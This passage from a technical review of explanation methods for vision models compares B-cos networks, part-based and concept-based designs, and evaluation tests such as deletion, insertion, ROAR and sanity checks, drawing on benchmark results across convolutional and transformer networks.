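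The output cannot exceed the length of the input, and equals it only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. To produce high scores for the right class, training has to align the weights with patterns that occur in the images. The rows of the final matrix therefore tend to look like the objects they detect, and Böhle displays them directly as pictures.

For a fixed input, the second unit multiplies $(3, 4)$ by the weights $(0.6, 0)$. Each layer is likewise linear for that input, so the whole network reduces to one matrix, $W(x)$, that reproduces its output. Because there are no biases, the contributions $W(x)_{c,i}\, x_i$ add up exactly to the logit of class $c$. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the design to transformers. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which adapts it to graph data, notes that ReLU networks can also be rewritten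 as input-dependent linear maps. But they generally lack the alignment between weights and input that makes the B-cos matrix readable, which distinguishes B-cos networks more than exactness does.

An exact sum still doesn't show what would happen if a feature were absent. The unit with weights $(1, 0)$ assigns its output of 1.8 entirely to the first feature. But setting the second feature to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3:

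| | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Fall in output when the feature is removed | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

Integrated Gradients shows that the second feature lowers the output, because it accounts for the change in the cosine. The B-cos map faithfully describes the multiplication the network performed on this input, but a different input would change that multiplication.

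Exact maps can still be hard to read. Wróbel and colleagues describe the built-in explanations of B-cos transformers as comparatively noisy unless the network begins with a few convolutional layers. They also apply DAVE to these networks.

### What retraining costs

B-cos explanations exist only for networks with B-cos layers, so they can't explain an ordinary network that is already in use. Böhle reports that B-cos versions of several convolutional networks are about as accurate on ImageNet as the ordinary versions. Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute, but Wróbel and colleagues cite a technique called B-cosification, which fine-tunes an existing network into a B-cos network with a fraction of that compute. The result is a new network, so its explanations may not be true of the original.

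*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) includes a B-cos transformer in a comparison on eleven image datasets. The transformer averaged 83.2% accuracy, while the best of the other existing interpretable models averaged 93.7%. It scored only 59.2% on types of aircraft but beat all the other existing models on dog breeds. The models started from different pre-trained networks, so the difference in accuracy isn't due to interpretability alone.

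Some classifiers explain a prediction through parts of the object, such as a bird's head or wing. In a transformer, the tokens over the wing also carry information from elsewhere in the image. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed a part's pixels from the image, five existing models still credited that part with 62% to 108% of its original evidence. Their own model, IsoPartFormer, provides a cleaner estimate of each part's evidence.

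IsoPartFormer encodes each of six parts without access to the others and lets them exchange information only in pairs. The logit is the exact sum of up to six part terms and 15 pair terms. On three datasets, isolating the parts lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the same model with full attention.

In return, the contributions predict the effect of removal, unlike those of the B-cos unit above. On 200 photographs of birds, the rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94. The guarantee takes the division into parts as given, but features of the whole image determine where each part lies, and each part's weight depends on its share of the object's area.

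Language models allow a similar design at a different point. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, in which a layer of named concepts sits between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible next token. If the concepts have strengths $c_k$ and directions $e_k$, and $r$ holds whatever they fail to capture, then the logit for token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\, (e_k \cdot W_y) + r \cdot W_y$$

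where $W_y$ is the final layer's weight vector for that token. The sum is exact for the same reason as in class activation mapping, because only a linear step follows. How the transformer arrived at the concept strengths remains as hard to explain as in any other model, and attributing them to words in the prompt requires a separate method.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. Preparing the data probably took more resources, since the developers, Guide Labs, built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens. They report average benchmark performance within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also found that the concept layer's overhead stayed fixed as their models grew. Guide Labs was evaluating its own product, and the comparison models also differed in their training data.

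### Where each method is defined

The requirements differ more than the shared label "architecture-specific" suggests:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Where it is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Attention matrices over all tokens and a token to read from | Shares that sum to one, with no link to the score | Networks without such matrices or such a token |
| Chefer and colleagues | The same, plus gradients and LRP rules | Conserved relevance inside the network, but not in the map | The same, and layers without a rule |
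| AttnLRP | A rule for every layer or operation | Conserved relevance at products, but not at the softmax | Layers without a rule |
| LeGrad | Attention matrices and gradients | Nothing about the total | Networks that never compute attention weights |
| DAVE | Layers of the form $L(X)X + B$, and an input that can be shifted and rotated | An exact sum before averaging, apart from biases | Text, and layers that don't fit the form |
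| B-cos | Training or fine-tuning with B-cos layers | Contributions that sum exactly to the logit | Every other network |

This is why rollout and AttnLRP applied to only one of the seven transformers in the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. Besides the missing [CLS] token, rollout faces another obstacle in Swin, which merges tokens between stages, so its attention matrices from different stages have different sizes. EfficientViT, which supplied two of the seven networks, replaces softmax attention with a linear formula. One could define something like rollout for these networks, but it would be a new method with its own assumptions.

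AttnLRP's published software can apply generic rules to the other six networks, but these don't treat attention separately. Nishankar and colleagues left those results blank because a poor score could have come from the wrong rules instead of the method. Captum's version of LRP doesn't run on these networks. Rules for elementary operations, as in DynamicLRP, could overcome much of this limitation. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM ran on all seven transformers and on the convolutional network in the same benchmark, although Grad-CAM needed a different layer for the one transformer that classifies from [CLS].

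## How can an attribution map be tested?

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew them, we wouldn't need to estimate them. Knowing what a cat looks like doesn't tell us what the network used to recognise one.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attribution map's appearance can be misleading. It compares attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that highlights sharp transitions in a picture without using a network or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detected edges. A map that outlines a bird can look like a good explanation for the label "bird" even if the network relied on something else.

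### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests change the image in the order of the attributions and record the score. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels or regions by attribution, highest first.
2. Record the target score for the original image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked few per cent with a fill-in value and record the new score.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
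5. Plot the score against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test starts from the filled-in image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the usual fill-ins as zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

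Suppose a photograph has four regions of equal size, and a map for "cat" ranks them as face, body, grass and sky:

| Regions removed or restored | Score in deletion | Score in insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Face | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Face and body | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Face, body and grass | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.90 |

If straight lines join the points, the deletion area is $(0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0)/4 = 0.31$ and the insertion area is $(0.05 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.45)/4 = 0.70$. The insertion area minus the deletion area is 0.39. Kim and colleagues used this difference to compare paths, and some papers call it "faithfulness".

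Deletion rewards a map for finding regions the score cannot do without, and insertion rewards it for finding regions that are enough by themselves. The two can disagree completely. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ran both tests on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network, with black as the fill-in:

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
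|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |

In a comparison of 11 existing methods, Integrated Gradients came first on deletion and last on insertion, probably because its highest-ranked pixels are scattered. Deletion blackens those pixels, which covers the whole picture with specks and may confuse the network even if little evidence is gone. Insertion restores them on a black background, which produces only specks.

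The choice of fill-in can also change how methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six methods changed with the fill-in. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) tried three fill-ins on the network ConvNeXt and concluded that the ranking appears stable. When the same fill-in was used for both deletion and insertion, RISE scored higher than Integrated Gradients with all three: noise, zeros and blur. But in the paper's main results for ConvNeXt, which use zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, Integrated Gradients scored higher than RISE, 0.332 to 0.253.

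A random ranking of the pixels is an easy and useful control, because a deletion area can be hard to interpret on its own. On a set of industrial images, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found deletion areas for Grad-CAM of 0.486 on a ResNet and 0.544 on a DenseNet, compared with 0.498 and 0.508 for pixels in random order.

Both tests also use only the order of the attributions, and they remove the lowest-ranked pixels only after all the others. Wu and colleagues propose a coefficient called SaCo that avoids both problems. It divides the pixels into groups by rank, replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour and records the drop in score. For each pair of groups, it adds the difference in their attributions if the group with the higher attribution caused the larger drop, and subtracts it otherwise. Suppose three groups have attributions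 of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs contribute 3, 5 and −2, and dividing their sum of 6 by the total of the differences, 10, gives 0.6. Across images, SaCo's rank correlation with four older removal tests was only about 0.2, while those tests correlated with one another at 0.48. The word "faithfulness" may therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

### Retraining after removal

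Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score in such tests may fall because the altered image is strange, not because evidence is missing. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there.

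Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. It computes an attribution map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are removed, the better the map. Testing 18 methods at five levels of removal, with five networks for each combination, takes 450 training runs per image collection.

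Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset, in which only four of 16 features were informative, to show why retraining can help. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

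On the photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but two later papers did, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when pixels were removed according to Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a similar contrast and remarks that Integrated Gradients did poorly despite satisfying its axioms.

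These results don't settle which method is more faithful, because ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the maps explain. Suppose the original network recognises cats by the left eye alone. A map that highlights the left eye is correct, but a network retrained on images without that eye can use the right eye instead, so accuracy doesn't fall and the map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features, which is partly why they test several levels of removal.

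Redundancy also favours smooth maps. A network can reconstruct an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a solid patch. In the 2021 experiment, smoothing the maps of another method raised its result to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurred maps. Highlighting scattered pixels may therefore improve Integrated Gradients' result in deletion without retraining but worsen it in ROAR.

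*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another flaw. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole where the object was. The retrained network can get the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

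They express this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask of removed pixels $M$ and the filled-in image $x'$,

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the network can recover the mask from the image, for example when the removed pixels are all filled with a colour that appears nowhere else.

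Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each gap by interpolating from nearby pixels and adding noise, which makes the mask hard to recover. They found that retraining then made little difference, so ROAD omits it and saves up to 99% of the computation. ROAD also ranked Integrated Gradients and two of its variants consistently, whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this kind of interpolation works only for images, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD is also biased towards blurred maps.

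### What a high score proves

If insertion and deletion define a good map, one can optimise them directly, as Møller and colleagues did in October 2026 with Ra-NEM. They trained a second network to rank pixels and left the explained network unchanged. During training, they repeatedly drew a number $k$ at random, kept the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, filled in the rest and rewarded a high probability for the original class. They drew $k$ at random because the insertion area is the average score over every possible number of restored pixels.

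Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 over four networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs it had not trained on, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. On VGG16, however, it scored 0.395 and came fifth, behind RISE at 0.532.

We would expect a high average from a method trained on nearly the same quantity as the test measures. The average shows that the chosen pixels, surrounded by these particular fill-ins, usually keep the class probability high, but not that the network relied on those pixels in the original photograph. Møller and colleagues are fairly open about this, since they present their method as the right one for a user who cares about these curves.

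Zhang and McMillan give strong evidence that the difference matters. They also optimised the insertion curve directly for each photograph, reaching areas of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, far above Grad-CAM's. To find the internal channels that supported the prediction on the original photograph, they then switched channels off one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the probability most, until the probability had fallen by half. They repeated the insertion test with these channels still off. The optimised rankings kept 79% and 82% of their insertion area, while Grad-CAM kept 39% and 43%, which shows that the optimised images were reaching the right class largely through other parts of the network.

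In another check, they replaced the photograph with a black image. Optimising the mask still produced the requested class for 93% to 100% of targets on five convolutional networks. Since a black image contains no evidence for any class, the mask's pattern must have produced the class.

Subtracting the deletion area does not expose the problem. The optimised rankings had poor deletion areas, 0.185 on VGG16 and 0.207 on ResNet50, but the differences, 0.544 and 0.642, are still higher than Grad-CAM's 0.351 and 0.424. Zhang and McMillan did not test Ra-NEM, so nobody knows how much of its score arises this way. Their own check has weaknesses too, because switching off channels can put the network into unnatural states.

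A single ranking also can't always give the best set of regions at every size. Suppose region C alone gives a score of 0.5, regions A and B give 0.1 each, and A and B together give 0.9. The best single region is C, but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking is best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the curve finds the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one, but they concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build rankings by searching for regions that raise the tested score. In one example, choosing the first few regions jointly instead of one by one raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889.

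### Tests of location

Localisation tests compare a map with the position of the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. The energy-based version measures the share of positive attribution inside the box:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} \max(0, a_i)}{\sum_i \max(0, a_i)}$$

Large boxes make both versions too easy. If the box fills 80% of the picture, a uniform map scores 0.8 on the energy-based version. Nishankar and colleagues replaced the boxes with exact outlines of the objects and found that Grad-CAM and its relatives had scored high with boxes largely because of this effect.

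Draelos and Carin's objection that the network may rely on the background also applies here. If a classifier uses the water to recognise boats, a faithful map highlights pixels outside the box and loses marks for doing so. A program that finds the main object in any picture would pass the test without running the classifier.

The grid pointing game reduces this ambiguity. It joins photographs of different classes, for example four in a two-by-two grid, and computes an attribution map for one class at a time. The map's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls in the cell containing that class. If the four cells hold 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive attribution and the first contains the boat, the map for "boat" scores 0.6, compared with 0.25 for a uniform map. Attribution to the water around the boat doesn't lower the score, because the water is in the same cell. However, the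 network probably wasn't trained on such grids, and another cell may contain real evidence for the class, such as a lake beneath a duck. The test also can't show whether the map highlights the right part of the cell.

Synthetic data gives the experimenter more control. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain both a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape, so the correct map for the same picture differs between the two networks. In FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds, each bird is made of separate parts, so the software can redraw it without its beak and leave no hole in the picture. The change in the network's score shows how much the beak mattered. This evidence is much clearer than evidence from photographs, but a method that works on simple drawn birds may not work on photographs.

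### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should at least change when the network loses what it has learned. In their first test, they replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps after each stage. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

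| Method | Effect of random weights on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | The signs change, but the object stays visible | Depends on the measure |

For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. When the maps' absolute values were compared, the correlation stayed high, and the bird in the photograph was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. This happens because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ gives every black pixel an attribution of zero when the baseline is black. For a handwritten digit on a black background, even a network with random weights therefore produces a map in the shape of the digit.

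The second test randomises the data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned what a "3" looks like in general. The Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected, but the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit clearly, although the signs of the attributions changed. An analyst who looked only at absolute values could easily mistake the Integrated Gradients maps for valid explanations.

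Passing is only weak evidence that a method works, because a method could pass by returning noise that depends on the weights. Grad-CAM passes, but for a classifier described in an earlier section, it highlighted a strip of the image that could not affect any score.

Failing the test is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the outcome depends on the task. For a photograph of a single bird on a plain background, maps from trained and random networks may look alike because there is little else to highlight. When the paper used pictures with several objects, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the modified test.

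The choice of similarity measure also affects the result for Grad-CAM. In Adebayo and colleagues' own results, Grad-CAM scored highest on structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, along with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. Its maps changed as little as theirs by that measure.

Averages can also hide a dependence. In Møller and colleagues' version of the test, a method passes if the rank correlation is near zero. Grad-CAM++ appears to pass with an average of −0.082 over three convolutional networks, but the individual correlations are 0.240, −0.002 and −0.485. On the third network, VGG16, the map from random weights was partly an inverted copy of the original.

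### Stability under small changes

If two photographs differ only by faint noise and get the same score, a user would expect similar maps. Stability tests add small disturbances $\delta$ to the image and measure how far the map $A$ moves, for example by

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq r} \frac{\|A(x + \delta) - A(x)\|}{\|A(x)\|}$$

where $r$ limits the size of the disturbance. Max-Sensitivity takes the largest change, usually over a random sample of disturbances, and Average Sensitivity takes the mean. Dividing by the size of the original map corrects for the scale of the attributions, which distorted one of Myana and colleagues' comparisons.

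On ResNet50, Møller and colleagues measured an Average Sensitivity of 1.360 for Integrated Gradients and 0.284 for Grad-CAM++ (lower is more stable). On a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients was more stable. Part of Grad-CAM++'s advantage on ResNet50 probably comes from its coarse grid, since pixel noise partly cancels within each cell.

A method that returned the same picture for every input would get a perfect result on a stability test. An unstable map can also be accurate. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the attributions switch suddenly because a different feature starts to limit the score. Stability tests are therefore most informative when the experimenter also checks how much the score and its slopes changed.

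Random noise also gives only a lower bound on how much a map can change. Zhang and McMillan note that a deliberately chosen disturbance can change a map drastically while the predicted class stays the same.

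## Which methods do better in direct comparisons?

No method comes first on every measure, and the ranking depends on the test, the network and sometimes the code. Grad-CAM usually locates objects better than Integrated Gradients, except on networks with linear attention. On transformers that classify from [CLS], methods that combine attention with gradients or relevance rules mostly do better than Integrated Gradients.

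### Early comparisons on vision transformers

Chefer and colleagues tested their own method on vision transformers and a text classifier. It did better than explanations from attention alone, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026). The method also did well in two later comparisons by other teams.

Wu and colleagues compared ten methods on three transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) and three image collections. Their version of Grad-CAM weights the attention heads in the [CLS] row of the last block. They don't give the baseline or the number of steps for Integrated Gradients in the main paper.

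Their SaCo coefficient, described in the previous section, runs from −1 to 1, and a random map should score about 0. These are averages over the three transformers on ImageNet, with the pixels divided into 5, 10 or 20 groups:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM, [CLS] row | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Attention in the last block | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
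| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Transformer-MM | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Transformer-MM, a later method by Chefer's team, weights attention by its gradients and combines all layers. With ten groups, weighting the last block's attention by its gradients raised the coefficient from 0.18 to 0.38, while combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.25.

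The number of groups affects how the other methods compare. Grad-CAM is slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients with five groups and behind it with ten or twenty. Rollout's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.18 to 0.02.

On older tests, Integrated Gradients had the best results of all the methods when the most important pixels were removed first, and the worst when the least important were removed first. The second order leaves only the highest-ranked pixels, so it is an insertion test run backwards, with the image's mean colour replacing the removed pixels. Zhang and McMillan's results on convolutional networks, described in the previous section, show the same pattern.

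### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The broadest comparison is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. They explained the predicted class for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The networks were:

- ResNet-50, a convolutional network
- ViT-B/16, the original transformer design
- Swin-B, which computes attention within windows
- PVT-v2, which shrinks the keys and values before attention
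- MaxViT-S, which combines local attention with a sparse grid across the image
- MobileViT-v2, a hybrid of convolutions and attention
- EfficientViT in two sizes, B1 and B2, with linear attention

They used pytorch-grad-cam to apply Grad-CAM to each network's last feature map, except in ViT-B/16, where they used the first normalisation layer of the last block because the final patch tokens have no gradient. They used Captum for Integrated Gradients but didn't state the baseline or the number of steps, which Captum sets to 50 by default.

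Before scoring, they took the absolute value of every map. This doesn't change Grad-CAM maps, which have no negative values, but it discards the signs in Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP maps, so those two methods were scored without some of the information they produce.

In the table, "box" is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. "Outline" is the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline. The last two columns give Max-Sensitivity, where lower means more stable:

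| Network | Integrated Gradients, box | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM, outline | Integrated Gradients, sensitivity | Grad-CAM, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1.94 |
| Swin-B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
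| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

A random point lands in the box 61% of the time, and a random map has 18% of its attribution inside the outline. Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16. AttnLRP had a box score of 0.83 and a sensitivity of 0.93. Rollout had a box score of 0.64, barely better than chance, and a sensitivity of 0.09. Rollout is very stable because its maps are nearly flat and have little structure that could change.

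Grad-CAM was also faster, taking 27 milliseconds per map, compared with 41 for rollout, 57 for AttnLRP, 480 for Integrated Gradients and 670 for RISE. Occlusion took 11 seconds.

### Why the rankings did not transfer

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by box score on each network and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

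Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM fail on different networks. Integrated Gradients scores 0.92 on ResNet-50 but only 0.62 to 0.66, close to chance, on ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. It scores 0.90 on the hybrid and on both networks with linear attention. The grid patterns that patches leave in pixel gradients may explain part of the drop, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

Grad-CAM does well except on models with linear attention. EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, still ends in a 7 by 7 grid, so Grad-CAM has positions to display. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information so widely that the grid no longer shows where the object is. As evidence, they report that across 20 images, feature strength varied less over the grid in EfficientViT (0.29 relative to the mean) than in Swin (0.56).

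That explanation is plausible, but 20 images and two network families are weak evidence for it. The benchmark also didn't test whether the layers after the feature map contribute. Grad-CAM shows exact contributions only if those layers are global average pooling followed by a single linear layer, and the benchmark doesn't check which networks meet this condition.

The low rank correlation also deserves somewhat less weight. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so their order depends on differences of one or two percentage points. A ranking with so many near-ties would correlate poorly with any other ranking, even if the methods behaved similarly on both networks.

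For PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and the two EfficientViTs, 43 of the 44 box scores are even hundredths, such as 0.90 or 0.64. About half should be odd if the scores come from 1,000 images, as the paper states, while 50 images would produce only even ones. Some of these scores may therefore come from a smaller sample, which would make small differences between them meaningless. The finding that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT is more reliable, because the outline scores also show it.

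With only eight networks, the statistical tests can distinguish the methods only roughly. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had the best average rank for box scores, but only the plain gradient and gradient times input were significantly worse. The difference between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients looks large in the table but was not statistically significant in this test.

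### Why boxes flattered Grad-CAM

The average box covers 59% of the picture, while the object covers 18%, so roughly two thirds of a typical box is background. A Grad-CAM map on a 7 by 7 grid is a smooth blob made of cells 32 pixels wide, and its peak usually lies near the middle of the picture. That peak will fall inside a large central box on almost every image, whether or not the blob follows the object's shape.

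With outlines instead of boxes, Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, so about half of its attribution lies outside the object. But Nishankar and colleagues also changed the measure, from the brightest pixel alone to the whole map. A map can peak on the object and still extend past its edges, so part of the fall comes from the stricter measure and would have occurred with boxes too.

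They conclude that Grad-CAM's dominance largely disappears when methods are scored against object outlines instead of boxes, but their own results are more favorable to it. Among the six methods they scored this way, Grad-CAM was best on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. On ResNet-50 and MobileViT-v2 it tied for best with VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added. VarGrad beat it on PVT-v2 and both EfficientViTs. Scoring against boxes exaggerated how precisely Grad-CAM locates objects more than it exaggerated Grad-CAM's rank.

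The outline test did not include Integrated Gradients, rollout or AttnLRP. Gradient times input, the tested method most similar to Integrated Gradients, scored between 0.29 and 0.46 and did worse than Grad-CAM on six of the eight networks.

### Stability and faithfulness in the benchmark

Grad-CAM was more stable than Integrated Gradients on six networks, though only marginally on EfficientViT-B2. On ViT-B/16, which method appears more stable depends on the implementation of Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with their own short implementation, which reads from the same normalisation step, and Grad-CAM's average sensitivity was 0.27 instead of 1.94. Integrated Gradients scored 1.11, between the two.

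Grad-CAM++ has a more serious stability problem. In the repeated test on ViT-B/16, its median sensitivity was 2.0, but the average was 18.1 and the worst image reached 523. On MaxViT-S it failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images, but on Swin-B it was as stable as Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failures to the denominator in the method's weights, which can approach zero when every token attends to every other.

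The formula given earlier for convolutional networks, with denominator $2 + g_{ij}T$, shows how this could happen. After a ReLU, the total activation $T$ can't be negative, so for positive gradients the denominator never drops below 2. A token's entries can be negative, so with tokens the denominator can drop below 2 even when the gradients are positive.

The benchmark gives little evidence about faithfulness. One of its two measures, Faithfulness Correlation, hides random sets of 224 features, a tiny part of an image with 50,176 pixels, and compares the change in the output with their attributions. The average scores over the images all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods ($p = 0.57$).

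The other measure, Faithfulness Estimate, hides features in larger steps and came close to separating the methods ($p = 0.055$ after correction for multiple tests):

| Network | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.035 | 0.229 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Swin-B | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.213 | −0.005 |
| MaxViT-S | −0.056 | −0.093 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.011 | −0.005 |
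| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.076 | 0.149 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.028 | 0.114 |

On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored −0.025 and rollout −0.120. Grad-CAM did better than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and on both EfficientViTs, where its maps missed the object most often. These numbers are too noisy to support firm conclusions, but some of the misplaced maps may have correctly shown what the network used.

### Wafer maps and the native-readout hypothesis

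*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026, offers a general rule for choosing a method. Its native-readout hypothesis is that an explanation is more faithful the closer it stays to the operations the model uses to reach its decision. Rollout should therefore suit a transformer with a [CLS] token, because it uses the attention matrices that carry information to that token. Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients, which the paper considers further from the model's own operations.

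The main data are 64-by-64-pixel maps of semiconductor wafers that show which chips failed. About 173,000 carry one of nine labels for the defect pattern. The researchers trained four networks from scratch, three times each, and paired each network with one method. They did not test Integrated Gradients, although it would run on all four.

The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better. The first column of numbers averages 594 results over three training runs, and the others come from one run with 198 images:

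| Network and method | Zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Same method, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Under zero fill, rollout clearly finds pixels that matter to ViT-Tiny, while Grad-CAM does little or no better than a random order on the other three networks. Random orders score similarly on all four networks, so the gap can't be explained by ViT-Tiny losing confidence faster whatever is removed. Differences in accuracy don't explain it either. ViT-Tiny was the weakest classifier, but the gap remained on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly, where the areas were 0.216 for rollout and 0.45 to 0.55 for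 Grad-CAM.

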